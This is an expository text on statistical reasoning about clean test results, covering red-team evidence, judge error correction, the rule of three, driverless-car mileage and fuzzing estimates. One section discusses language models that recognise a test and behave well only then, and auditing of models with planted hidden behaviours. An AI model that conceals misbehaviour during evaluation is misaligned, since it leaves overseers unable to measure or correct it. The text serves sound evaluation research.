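When q1 is larger than q0, each bit halves the odds that the system is unsafe.

Suppose a procedure finds harm in 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. A clean result multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, which is 3.17 bits of evidence that it is acceptable. If the odds start even, one clean result lowers the probability that the system is unsafe from 50% to 10%.

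Now suppose the procedure finds harm in 90% of unsafe systems but also in 85% of acceptable ones. A clean result multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by 0.1/0.15, or two thirds, which is 0.58 bits of evidence. Five clean repetitions provide 2.92 bits, less than one repetition of the other procedure. If the two rates were equal, a clean result would provide no evidence, as in the octreotide trial. A reader needs both rates to judge a clean run, so it isn't enough for a red team to report only how often its attacks succeed against unsafe models.

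If acceptable systems never fail and the oracle raises no false alarms, q0 is zero and q1 is the detection probability d. The measure then reduces to the earlier formula, which gives 4.3 bits for a search with d = 0.95.

Kaur's percentages are illustrative rather than measured. To measure q1, a tester needs reference systems that are known to be unsafe. Kaur notes that AI laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their tests find the harm. A few reference models are not enough for a precise estimate. If a procedure finds harm in nine out of ten, q1 could plausibly be as low as 0.55. With q0 at 0.1, a clean repetition would then provide about one bit of evidence instead of 3.17.

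Measuring q0 is harder because it requires models known to be acceptable. If the tester can only establish an upper bound on q0, using that bound in the formula gives a cautious estimate of the evidence, provided the bound is below q1.

The number of repetitions is also easy to overstate. An expert who sends 100 messages, adapting each to the previous reply, has completed one campaign, not 100 independent trials. An independent repetition starts over with a different person or random seed and uses no information from earlier attempts.

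Even then, repetitions can all miss the same unsafe models. Suppose a procedure always finds harm in nine out of ten unsafe models and never finds it in the tenth. Its q1 is 0.9. Five independent repetitions will all miss one unsafe model in ten, although multiplying their individual miss rates (0.1^5) would predict one in 100,000.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Automated judges miss some harmful responses, so the rate they report can be too low. If a judge catches a share s of violations and raises no false alarms, the observed rate is s times the true rate. An upper bound b on the observed rate therefore becomes an upper bound of

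b / s

on the true rate. For example, suppose a sample shows that the judge would flag at most 0.3% of responses. If it catches 40% of violations, the true rate could be as high as 0.75%. If it catches 20%, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%. The bound is still valid if the judge sometimes flags harmless responses, because false alarms only raise the observed rate.

The share s is an estimate, so a careful tester uses a low value that the data still support. If b and s each come from a method that is right 95% of the time, the combined bound is right at least 90% of the time. The correction is unnecessary if the tester used the same judge to measure the detection probability d with planted violations, because d then already includes the judge's misses.

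The bound should be divided by s, rather than the observed rate, because a judge that flags nothing gives an observed rate of zero, which stays zero after division however poor the judge is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes this problem in AI agents that handle transactions, where a judge caught only about a fifth of known defect patterns and reported no defects on one system. The paper concludes that a near-zero rate from such a judge is uninformative. That would be too pessimistic if s were known to be 0.2, since the bound would only be five times larger. But the paper measured the judge on defect patterns, not individual turns of conversation, so it did not have the s that this calculation needs.

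To estimate the true rate rather than an upper bound, a tester also needs f, the share of harmless responses that the judge wrongly flags. The standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, is

true rate = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

If a judge flags 3% of responses, catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, the implied true rate of violations is (0.03 − 0.01)/(0.80 − 0.01), or about 2.5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both estimate the judge's error rates from a separate set of responses that people have labelled. When violations are rare, that set needs extra violations added to it. If the true rate were one in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 responses would contain only about one violation, far too few to estimate the share that the judge catches.

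*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak. If s is 0.3 and f is 0.2, an observed rate of 22% implies a true rate of 20%, while 24% implies 40%. In that case, improving the judge is more useful than enlarging the sample.

### When a model recognises the test

Researchers also plant faults in language models by training them to misbehave in specific ways. *AuditBench* (2026) is a collection of such models for testing whether auditors can discover the behaviour without being told what it is. A planted behaviour may be too weak to count as a fault, so someone has to confirm it before the test.

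*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes such a check on 13 AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and much more often than an ordinary model did. Seven passed, and the paper's detection method worked on all of them. If it had failed on the other six and the researchers had counted those failures, its detection rate would have been 54%, even though those models may have had little to detect.

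The check also makes the result less general, because a real hidden behaviour could appear in far fewer than half of the relevant conversations. Even seven successes out of seven are compatible with a detection probability of about 0.65.

A harder problem arises if a model behaves well because it recognises the test. Kaur points out that q1 will then be too high if the tester measured it on a reference model that doesn't do this. Suppose the procedure finds harm in the reference model in 90% of campaigns, but an equally unsafe target recognises the test in 80% of campaigns and behaves well in those. The procedure will then find harm in the target in only 18% of campaigns. With q0 at 0.1, a clean campaign provides 0.13 bits of evidence, not 3.17.

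If the target recognises every test, q1 falls to zero. Acceptable models that don't change their behaviour would still fail 10% of the time, so a clean campaign would slightly raise the odds that the target is unsafe. The formula gives only the amount of evidence, so the tester has to check which of q1 and q0 is larger to know whether a clean campaign is evidence for or against safety. More campaigns may not help, because a cue that reveals one test may reveal all of them.

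Testers can partly address this problem by measuring q1 on a reference model that developers have trained both to misbehave and to hide it during tests. If the procedure still finds the harm, that is some evidence that it can overcome concealment. But the target may detect signs of a test that the reference model misses, in which case even this q1 will be too high.

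## Turning a clean run into an upper bound

Planted violations measure how well a search finds particular kinds of fault. A claim about a rate, such as "fails at most once in 1,000 uses", allows a more direct test. If the trials are a random sample of the use in question, the number of failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate, even if none fail.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% *upper confidence bound* is the value of p at which that chance is exactly 5%:

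(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The 95% upper bound is the violation rate at which a clean run of n trials would happen 5% of the time. For more than about 30 trials, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published this *rule of three* in 1983 in a medical article called "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After 100 operations without the complication, the upper bound on its risk is about 3%.

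For 300 clean trials, the exact bound is 0.994% and the rule of three gives 1%. For 520, the exact bound is 0.574%, or about one in 174, and the rule gives 0.577%.

A tester who knows which rate to rule out can turn the formula round to find the number of clean trials:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
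|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Ruling out a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. Kaur applies this to eight sets of prompts used to test the safety of language models. One, AdvBench, has 520 prompts, and the largest has 2,100. The last three columns below give the chance of *false certification*, where a model with the stated failure rate produces no failures.

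| Independent trials | Upper bound if all are clean | Clean run at 1 in 100 | Clean run at 1 in 1,000 | Clean run at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.19% | 8.1% | 77.9% | 97.5% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | almost 0 | 12.2% | 81.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 36.8% |

A clean run on AdvBench would therefore be strong evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100, but a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would pass more often than not. Whether that is good enough depends on the harm, since one rude reply in 1,000 may be tolerable but one usable set of instructions for a biological weapon is not.

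Showing that one model fails less often than another takes more trials than bounding either model's failure rate. Suppose a developer has cut a failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A developer with 520 clean results can bound the new model's failure rate, but usually can't show that it is lower than the old model's.

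### When a few trials fail

The same reasoning works when some trials fail. In Clopper and Pearson's 1934 method, the upper bound is the value of p that gives a 5% chance of seeing no more failures than the tester saw.

| Failures seen | Approximate 95% upper bound | Trials needed to rule out 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 299 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 473 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 628 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 773 |

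A plan that allows no failures needs the fewest trials, but it rejects many good systems. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses, a tenth of the limit, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. A tester who plans 473 trials from the start and allows one failure would reject the same system only 8% of the time.

Some software reports a two-sided interval, with both a lower and an upper bound. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of interval to bound the chance that a language model gives a harmful response to a particular prompt. This interval splits the 5% equally between the two ends, so a clean run gives an upper bound of about 3.7/n instead of 3/n. Both bounds are valid, but a reader comparing two reports needs to know which one each used. The result also depends on the model's settings. In one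 example from the paper, the same prompt produced no harmful responses at one setting of the model's randomness and four at a higher setting.

A test may look for several kinds of failure. If none of them occurs, 3/n is an upper bound on their combined rate, so it also holds for each kind separately. If some kinds occurred and the claim is about the rest, the tester needs a larger bound, because the results determined which kinds the claim covers. For M possible kinds, Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities*, give the simple bound ln(M/0.05)/n. With 20 kinds and 1,000 trials, the bound for each kind that did not occur is 0.6%, twice what the rule of three gives. M has to include the kinds that did occur, or the bound will be too low.

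Adding up separate bounds can also make the overall bound needlessly high, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose a product fails if any of its ten components fails, and each component has passed 300 separate trials. The bound for each component is 1%, and adding them gives 10% for the product. But the chance that all ten runs are clean depends almost entirely on the sum of the ten failure rates, and it drops below 5% once that sum reaches 1%. The bound for the whole product is therefore also about 1%.

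### What "95% confidence" does not mean

The 95% in a 95% upper bound describes the method. If many testers used the method on many systems, at least 95% of them would get a bound at or above the true failure rate. A 95% bound of 1% therefore doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 1%. Kalra and Paddock (2016) note in *Driving to Safety*, a study of driverless cars for the research organisation RAND, that once the data are in, a particular interval either contains the true rate or doesn't.

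The bound can be wrong for a much larger share of the systems that pass than of all the systems tested. Suppose a regulator runs 299 trials on each of 1,000 systems, of which 900 fail just over 1 time in 100 and the other 100 never fail. About 45 of the 900 will have a clean run by luck, and all of the other 100 will have one too. The regulator would then state a bound of 1% for about 145 systems and be wrong about 45 of them, or 31%. The method's guarantee still holds, because only 45 of the 1,000 systems got a wrong bound, but all 45 are among the systems that passed.

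### Predicting the next trials

To give the probability that a failure rate is low, a tester has to start with a *prior*, which states how likely each possible rate was before the test. A common choice is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean trials, the probability density of the rate p is then

(n + 1)(1 − p)^n

The chance that the next m trials are also clean is the average of (1 − p)^m over this distribution, which works out as

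(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 300 clean trials, the chance that the next 300 are all clean is 301/601, or just over one half, and the chance that the next 30 are all clean is 301/331, or 91%. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini pointed out this result in a 1993 article on safety-critical software. By this reasoning, a program that has run for a year without failing has only about an even chance of running for another year without failing.

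The uniform prior gives a 99% chance, before any testing, that the system's failure rate is above 1 in 100, so it is less neutral than it may look. The Jeffreys prior, another standard "neutral" choice, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1. It raises the chance that the next 300 trials are clean to 71% and lowers the 95% bound from 1% to 0.64%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* criticises such priors partly because they can lead to conflicting advice, and recommends a prior based on what people know about the risk.

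Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that a program never fails, and otherwise uses a uniform prior over its failure rate. After 300 clean trials, the engineer's probability that the program never fails is 99.7%. Most of that confidence comes from the assumption that a faulty program would probably fail often. If faulty programs typically fail once in a million uses, 300 clean trials provide almost no evidence that the program never fails.

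### One failure in a billion hours

Some systems need failure rates far below any in the tables above. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, write that designers of life-critical systems usually aim for a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. By the rule of three, ruling out one failure per billion hours takes three billion hours of clean operation, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would still take 34 years, and Butler and Finelli say testers can rarely afford more than ten.

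They then examined three possible ways around the problem. One is to test faster than real time, which works for a system that rarely has to act. If a system handles one input a day, and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, a day's operation takes a tenth of a second to test. Testers could then expect to see a failure within about 1.3 years if the system only just missed a target failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour mission. A 95% bound would take about four years. But a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, and at that rate the expected wait for a failure rises from 1.3 years to 1.14 million years.

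Another approach is to find and fix bugs, and extrapolate the fall in the failure rate. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after one fix and on 0.08% after six. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to these figures and calculated that the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. Finding the 23rd bug would take an expected 340,000 years (by coincidence, the same figure as above). For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug needed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

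The remaining idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two of them fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. When Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Testing also cannot establish independence at the required level. Two versions that fail together once in ten million hours would probably run for 100 years without a joint failure, which could easily persuade people that the failures are independent.

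Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either accept less demanding reliability targets or stop trying to show by experiment that software meets the current ones. Their argument doesn't rule out software this reliable, and some may exist, but engineers can't use tests to tell it apart from software that is a thousand times worse.

### How far driverless cars have driven

Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation for cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. If the cars do have fatal crashes, estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. At the time, Google's test cars had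 driven 1.3 million miles.

By the end of June 2026, the taxis of Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Even with no deaths, that distance would give an upper bound of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which narrowly misses the target. But people have died in crashes that involved Waymo cars. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes one in San Francisco in January 2025, the first fatal crash to involve a fully driverless car, and says that it was not Waymo's fault. A later article, *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*, reports that a motorcyclist died in Tempe, Arizona, after running into the back of a Waymo.

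The human figure includes every death, whoever caused it, so a fair comparison has to include these crashes. If they were the only two, the upper bound is 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The mileage is still too small to show whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers.

The evidence on more common crashes is much stronger. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. This implies about three such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. With three crashes, the upper bound is 0.029 per million miles, about a seventh of the human rate of 0.21. An independent study, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, covered about 50 million driverless miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile.

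Kalra and Paddock mainly concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving cars *before* releasing them. Waymo's record is consistent with that, because most of its miles come from a taxi service that was already carrying passengers. The miles also span many versions of the software, so the bound describes the fleet's past average and may not apply to the current version.

### Starting from partial confidence

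Engineers usually know something about a system before testing it. They may have proofs about some parts, or years of experience with similar designs. Littlewood, Strigini and other researchers at City University in London developed *conservative Bayesian inference*, which uses this knowledge without requiring a complete prior.

The assessor states only one thing, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000". Many priors fit that statement. The method picks the one that makes the final result worst. Let c be the initial confidence, g the rate it refers to, and b the higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out. In the worst case, the rate is exactly g with probability c and just above b with probability 1 − c. After n clean trials, the confidence that the rate is at most b is therefore at least

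c(1 − g)^n / ( c(1 − g)^n + (1 − c)(1 − b)^n )

With c = 90%, g = 1 in 10,000 and b = 1 in 1,000, reaching 95% confidence takes 830 clean trials, compared with 2,995 under the rule of three. That 95% is also the probability that the rate is below the limit, which the rule of three doesn't provide. But if the assessor starts with only 50% confidence, reaching 95% takes 3,270 trials.

For driverless cars, an assessor who is 90% confident that the death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate would need about 76 million clean miles instead of 275 million. For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, the same starting confidence in a rate ten times lower reduces the failure-free testing needed from 340,000 years to about 95,000. A realistic test of 10,000 hours would raise the assessor's 90% confidence by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. Littlewood and Strigini had already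 argued in 1993 that an assessor who ends up confident in a rate this low must have been almost as confident before the test.

The method is conservative only about what the assessor did not specify. If the initial 90% is too high, so is the result. The 90% must also come from evidence other than the trials, because otherwise the same results count twice. Like the rule of three, the formula assumes that the trials are independent and represent actual use.

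### Related trials

Test prompts often come in families. A tester may write 20 templates and fill in each 25 ways, giving 500 prompts. Like reworded versions of one question, these prompts are not 500 independent trials.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ between trials in the same family, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always give the same result. For families of size m, the effective number of trials is roughly

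n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 500 prompts are equivalent to about 147 independent ones, or 29% of the nominal number.

Kaur warns against putting this effective number into the formula for the upper bound, because the adjustment comes from a formula for the spread of an average and does not apply exactly to a clean run. A better approach is to model the variation between templates directly. One standard model, the beta-binomial, gives each template its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution. For the 500 prompts, the three calculations give quite different bounds:

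| Calculation | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| Treat all 500 prompts as independent | 0.6% |
| Beta-binomial model with correlation 0.1 | 1.2% |
| Treat them as 147 independent prompts | 2.0% |

If the correlation were 1, the test would amount to 20 trials and the bound would be 14%. The tester can't estimate the correlation from a clean run, because every result is the same. They have to estimate it from similar tests that produced failures, or assume a cautious value.

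It's easy to lose track of which unit is being counted. Kaur cites a report on Anthropic's Claude 2 model, in which four out of 328 prompts produced a response that the evaluators judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Counting each prompt as one trial gives a two-sided 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But the evaluators sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses. For one of the four prompts, about half the responses were harmful. A reader can therefore estimate the share of prompts that may produce a harmful response, but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is what a user would experience.

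### Test inputs unlike real ones

The bound applies to the mixture of inputs that the tester sampled. A system that never fails on that mixture can still fail often in use if the inputs that make it fail are common there but absent from the test.

Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On two measures of text similarity, the test prompts averaged 0.18 and 0.19 when compared with each other, but only 0.057 and 0.055 when compared with the real queries. The test prompts are therefore a poor sample of ordinary conversations. They may still be a good sample of attacks, which is what their designers meant them to resemble, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. Texts that look different may also have similar failure rates, so the gap in similarity is a reason for doubt but doesn't measure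 the size of the error.

A tester can sometimes extend the bound to real use by stating an assumption about how real inputs differ from test inputs. If no kind of input is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in the test, so a bound of 0.57% becomes 5.7%. If the test also left out a kind of input that makes up 2% of real use, all of those inputs might fail and raise the failure rate by up to 2 percentage points.

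It is usually better to sample the right mixture from the start, or to adjust the comparison. Waymo's cars drive more in some parts of each city than in others, so the company weights the human crash rates by where its cars drive. It can't do this for conditions its cars haven't driven in. None of the five metropolitan areas in its figures gets much snow, so those figures provide no bound for driving in snow.

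Even with a perfect sample of inputs, the upper bound can be lower than the failure rate in actual use if the judge misses failures or the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

### Stopping, fixing and retesting

The 5% error rate assumes that the tester fixed the number of trials in advance. Suppose a system's failure rate is exactly 1%, and a tester plans 299 trials to show that it is below 1%. If the system fails during those trials, the tester extends the run to 473 and accepts one failure in total. If it fails more than once, the tester extends the run to 628 and accepts two. Each step follows the table of failures above, but the chance of wrongly passing the system at some point is about 9%, not 5%.

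Choosing the best part of a longer record is much worse. In 3,000 trials of the same system, the tester should expect about 30 failures, but there is about an 81% chance that the record contains a clean stretch of at least 299 trials. A tester who reported only that stretch would claim a bound of 1%.

Stopping early because of a failure is harmless if the tester then rejects the system, since rejecting it can't cause a false pass. The tester needs to avoid a rule that allows another attempt after a bad result without adjusting the upper bound to account for it.

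After developers fix a fault, the tester can't simply count the earlier trials towards the bound, because those trials tested a different program and the repair may have introduced a new fault. Suppose a program passes 2,000 trials, fails one, and passes another 995 after the fix. The 995 trials of the current version support an upper bound of only 0.3% on the failure rate. Including the earlier 2,000 would lower the bound to 0.1%, but this requires a separate argument that the change could not have made anything worse, such as a proof that the new version behaves identically on every input that did not trigger the original fault.

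Starting again from zero after each fix is much better, but a clean run can still be misleading. Suppose each repair is useless and every version still fails once in 100 uses. Each new run of 299 trials has a 5% chance of being clean, so the chance of at least one clean run in ten is 40%. A developer who keeps patching and retesting will eventually get a pass, and the final report may mention only the last run.

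One remedy is to make each attempt harder to pass than the last. The tester can allow a 2.5% chance of a false pass on the first attempt and halve it on each later one, so that the chances never add up to more than 5%. To rule out a rate of 1 in 100, the first attempt then needs 368 clean trials, the second 437 and the third 505, a modest increase each time. Each attempt also needs fresh inputs, because developers may have fixed the program only for the old ones. If nobody planned for retests, the report should at least give the number of earlier attempts and what went wrong in each.

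### When an adversary chooses the inputs

All these bounds describe an average over random inputs, so they don't cover an attacker who can pick an input that fails. More clean trials lower the bound on that average but don't limit what the attacker can do.

Even an attacker with no special skill can try more often. If one random prompt in 1,000 gets a harmful response, an attacker who sends 1,000 independent prompts has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

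A tester can bound an attacker's chance of success by treating each whole attack campaign as one trial. If 20 independent campaigns all fail, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next one succeeds is 14%. The bound holds only if the next attacker comes from the same population as the 20, with similar skill, time and access. The most dangerous attackers may be better than anyone the tester could hire. Attackers also learn from each other, so once one publishes a method that works, the success rate of later campaigns can jump from nearly zero to nearly 100%, even if the system hasn't changed.

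## Estimating what the test has not yet seen

The upper bound from a clean run depends only on the number of trials, but a test usually records much more. A fuzzer's log lists which parts of a program it reached only once in a million inputs. A language model's probabilities show how likely a harmful answer was, even when the model gave a harmless one. Testers can use such details to estimate the chance of an event they haven't seen, as long as it resembles the rarest events they have seen.

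### The chance of something new

Suppose a fuzzer draws its inputs independently from a fixed distribution, and each input shows one behaviour, such as the path it takes through the program. A *singleton* is a behaviour that exactly one input has shown. The *discovery probability* is the chance that the next input shows a behaviour that no earlier input did. The Good-Turing estimate of it is

singletons / inputs

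If six of ten inputs take path A, two take B, one takes C and one takes D, there are two singletons, so the estimated chance that the next input takes a new path is 2/10. If the same ten inputs were run again in random order, the last would take a new path only if no other input shared its path, which is true of two of the ten. The chance that an eleventh input takes a new path should be close to the chance that the tenth did.

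If a behaviour has probability p, the chance that none of the first n inputs shows it but the next one does is p(1 − p)^n. The chance that exactly one of the first n inputs shows it is n × p(1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing this by n gives p(1 − p)^(n−1), which is the first expression with n − 1 in place of n. Summing over all behaviours shows that the estimate equals, on average, the discovery probability after n − 1 inputs. For large n, the difference of one input is negligible.

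A fuzzer with 20 singletons after a million inputs therefore has an estimated discovery probability of 20/1,000,000, or 1 in 50,000. It should need about 50,000 more inputs to find something new.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on the estimate during the Second World War, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. Ecologists later used it to judge how many species a survey of an area had missed, and Böhme brought it from ecology to fuzzing in 2018.

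Böhme cites a general guarantee that the estimate's mean squared error is less than 1/n. For a million inputs, this limits the typical error only to about 1 in 1,000, or 50 times the estimate in the example. The actual error is usually far smaller, but chance can strongly affect the estimate when there are few singletons. Even when three are expected, there is about a 5% chance of seeing none.

### When the estimate bounds the chance of a first crash

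Böhme counts a crash on a known path as a different behaviour from a normal run on that path, so a program's first crash is always a new behaviour. The chance that the next input causes a first crash therefore can't exceed the discovery probability, and in the example it should be at most about 2 in 100,000. This assumes that the fuzzer keeps drawing from the same distribution, that the program always responds to the same input in the same way, and that the oracle detects the crash.

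The estimate can be too low, because when a test finds no crash, every singleton comes from an input that worked. Suppose all inputs take the same path and one in a million crashes. A test of a million inputs then has a 37% chance of finding no crash. It would contain no singletons, so the estimate would be zero, although the true risk is one in a million.

The method assumes, as Böhme states, that the rare behaviours already found contain almost all the information about those still missing. This is plausible for a fault in rarely used code, but it fails for a fault like the one in FFmpeg's video decoder, where fuzzers had run the faulty line millions of times and only very unusual data triggered the fault.

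The rule of three doesn't need this hypothesis. For a million clean, independent inputs, it gives an upper bound of 3 in a million on the chance of a crash, which is lower than the Good-Turing estimate of 20 in a million. It is usually the better choice for a tester who has independent inputs and only wants to bound the chance of a crash. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for judging whether the fuzzer is still making progress. A run with 2,000 singletons gets the same upper bound as a run with 20, but it is finding new paths about 100 times as often.

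### A week on an image library

Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that decodes images. AFL found no crashes, but the singletons showed how the search was going:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Singleton paths | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated discovery probability | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.6 minutes | 15 minutes |
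| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

AFL's standard display shows only the time since the last new path. The search had slowed by a factor of about nine, but by this measure it seemed to be speeding up. The measure depends on a single event, so it can change by several orders of magnitude within seconds.

A related formula estimates how many paths the fuzzer could reach but hasn't. If f1 is the number of singletons and f2 the number of paths that exactly two inputs have taken, the estimate is

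f1² / (2 × f2)

After 12 hours, f2 was 70 and the estimate was about 1,430 missing paths. After 24 hours, f2 was 42 and the estimate was about 107, which suggested that AFL had found 98% of the paths it could reach. But AFL found roughly 300 more by the end of the week, nearly three times the estimate.

### Fuzzers that learn

AFL also breaks the assumption that inputs are drawn from a fixed distribution. It keeps inputs that reach new code and changes them further, so a fault that it was very unlikely to hit at first may become easy to hit later.

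The four-byte password example shows how far off this can make the estimate. Suppose a coverage-guided fuzzer first gets three of the four bytes right on its millionth input, and that this is the only singleton. The Good-Turing estimate is then one in a million. But if the fuzzer now changes one random byte of that input, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of completing the password and crashing the program.

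Böhme expected this bias to fade as a fuzzer makes fewer discoveries, and experiments on six programs seemed to support that. But three years later, in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimates designed for a fixed distribution substantially understate the risk when the fuzzer learns. An engineer who stops once the estimate looks acceptable might need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk is that low.

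They proposed two kinds of correction. One counts only the singletons that appeared after a recent point when the fuzzer saved a new input. The other makes a separate estimate for each saved input and weights each estimate by how often the fuzzer chooses that input to change.

### When one input reaches a thousand new blocks

Testers often count blocks of code instead of whole paths, and a single input can run thousands of blocks. Dividing the number of singletons by the number of inputs then estimates the average *number* of new blocks per input. That number can be far higher than the chance of reaching at least one new block, and can even exceed 1.

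Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, illustrate this with an imaginary program. Most inputs run 20 to 30 blocks, but a rare branch leads to about 1,000 more. Input 100 is the first to take that branch and input 190 is the second:

| Inputs so far | Singleton blocks | Singletons / inputs | Inputs containing a singleton | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 4 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.02 |
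| 100 | 1,021 | 10.21 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 190 | 1,533 | 8.07 | 3 | 0.02 |

The correction counts the inputs that contain at least one singleton, instead of the singletons themselves. A thousand singleton blocks from the same input then count once. The statisticians Ma and Chao devised this method with classical Chinese poems in mind, where several characters that appear nowhere else may share a line.

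A fuzzer can't store every block that every input ran, but Lee and Böhme show that the estimate doesn't require this. The fuzzer keeps the singleton blocks, grouped by the input that reached them first. When a later input reaches one of these blocks, the fuzzer removes the block from its group. The estimate uses the number of groups that still contain a block.

To test the correction, Lee and Böhme fuzzed eight widely used programs for 24 hours, 20 times each, with coverage guidance turned off so that the inputs were independent. To measure the true discovery probability after any number of inputs, they ran a second batch of the same size and counted how many of its inputs reached a block that the first batch had missed.

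After 24 hours of one run on the font library FreeType, 425 blocks were singletons, but only 59 inputs had reached one. In the next batch, 58 inputs reached something new. The corrected estimate, which uses the count of inputs, was almost exactly right, while the original, which uses the count of blocks, was about seven times too high. The correction helped much less on libpng, a smaller image library, where an input that reached one new block rarely reached others. Across the eight programs, the corrected estimate's error was typically about a fifth of the original's.

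The correction removes a safety margin along with the error. After one hour on FreeType, the corrected count was 57, but 61 inputs in the next batch reached something new. The corrected count can be too high or too low, so a tester shouldn't report it as an upper confidence bound.

The corrected estimate also remains a poor guide to the chance of a crash, because most new code doesn't crash. On four programs with bugs that the fuzzer could find within a day, its average error was between 38 and 348 times the actual chance of finding a new bug, compared with between 124 and 3,557 times for the original estimate.

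For fuzzers that learn, the results were much worse. The correction that counts only recent singletons gave estimates about 2,600 times too low on average. The one that treats each saved input separately gave estimates about 70 times too high, or about 33 times too high after Lee and Böhme also corrected for blocks that appear together. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, but an estimate 33 times too high is of little use for deciding when to stop. This is a serious limitation because most people use coverage-guided fuzzers.

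### Deciding when to stop

A stopping rule sets a rate of discovery below which the tester considers the search not worth continuing. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, give the example of stopping once a fuzzer reaches fewer than 10 new branches per 15 minutes. Another rule is to stop when the estimated discovery probability falls below a chosen level, such as one in a million. At 1,000 inputs a second, a probability of one in a million corresponds to one discovery about every 17 minutes.

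An estimate that is too high wastes time. Lee and Böhme compared when the measured discovery probability fell to a given level with when each estimate did, in minutes:

| Program and level | Measured | Corrected estimate | Good-Turing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite, 1 in 1,000 | 6 | 7 | 356 |
| SQLite, 1 in 10,000 | 329 | 348 | not within 24 hours |
| FreeType, 1 in 10,000 | 93 | 92 | 355 |
| zlib, 1 in 10 million | 241 | 551 | 693 |

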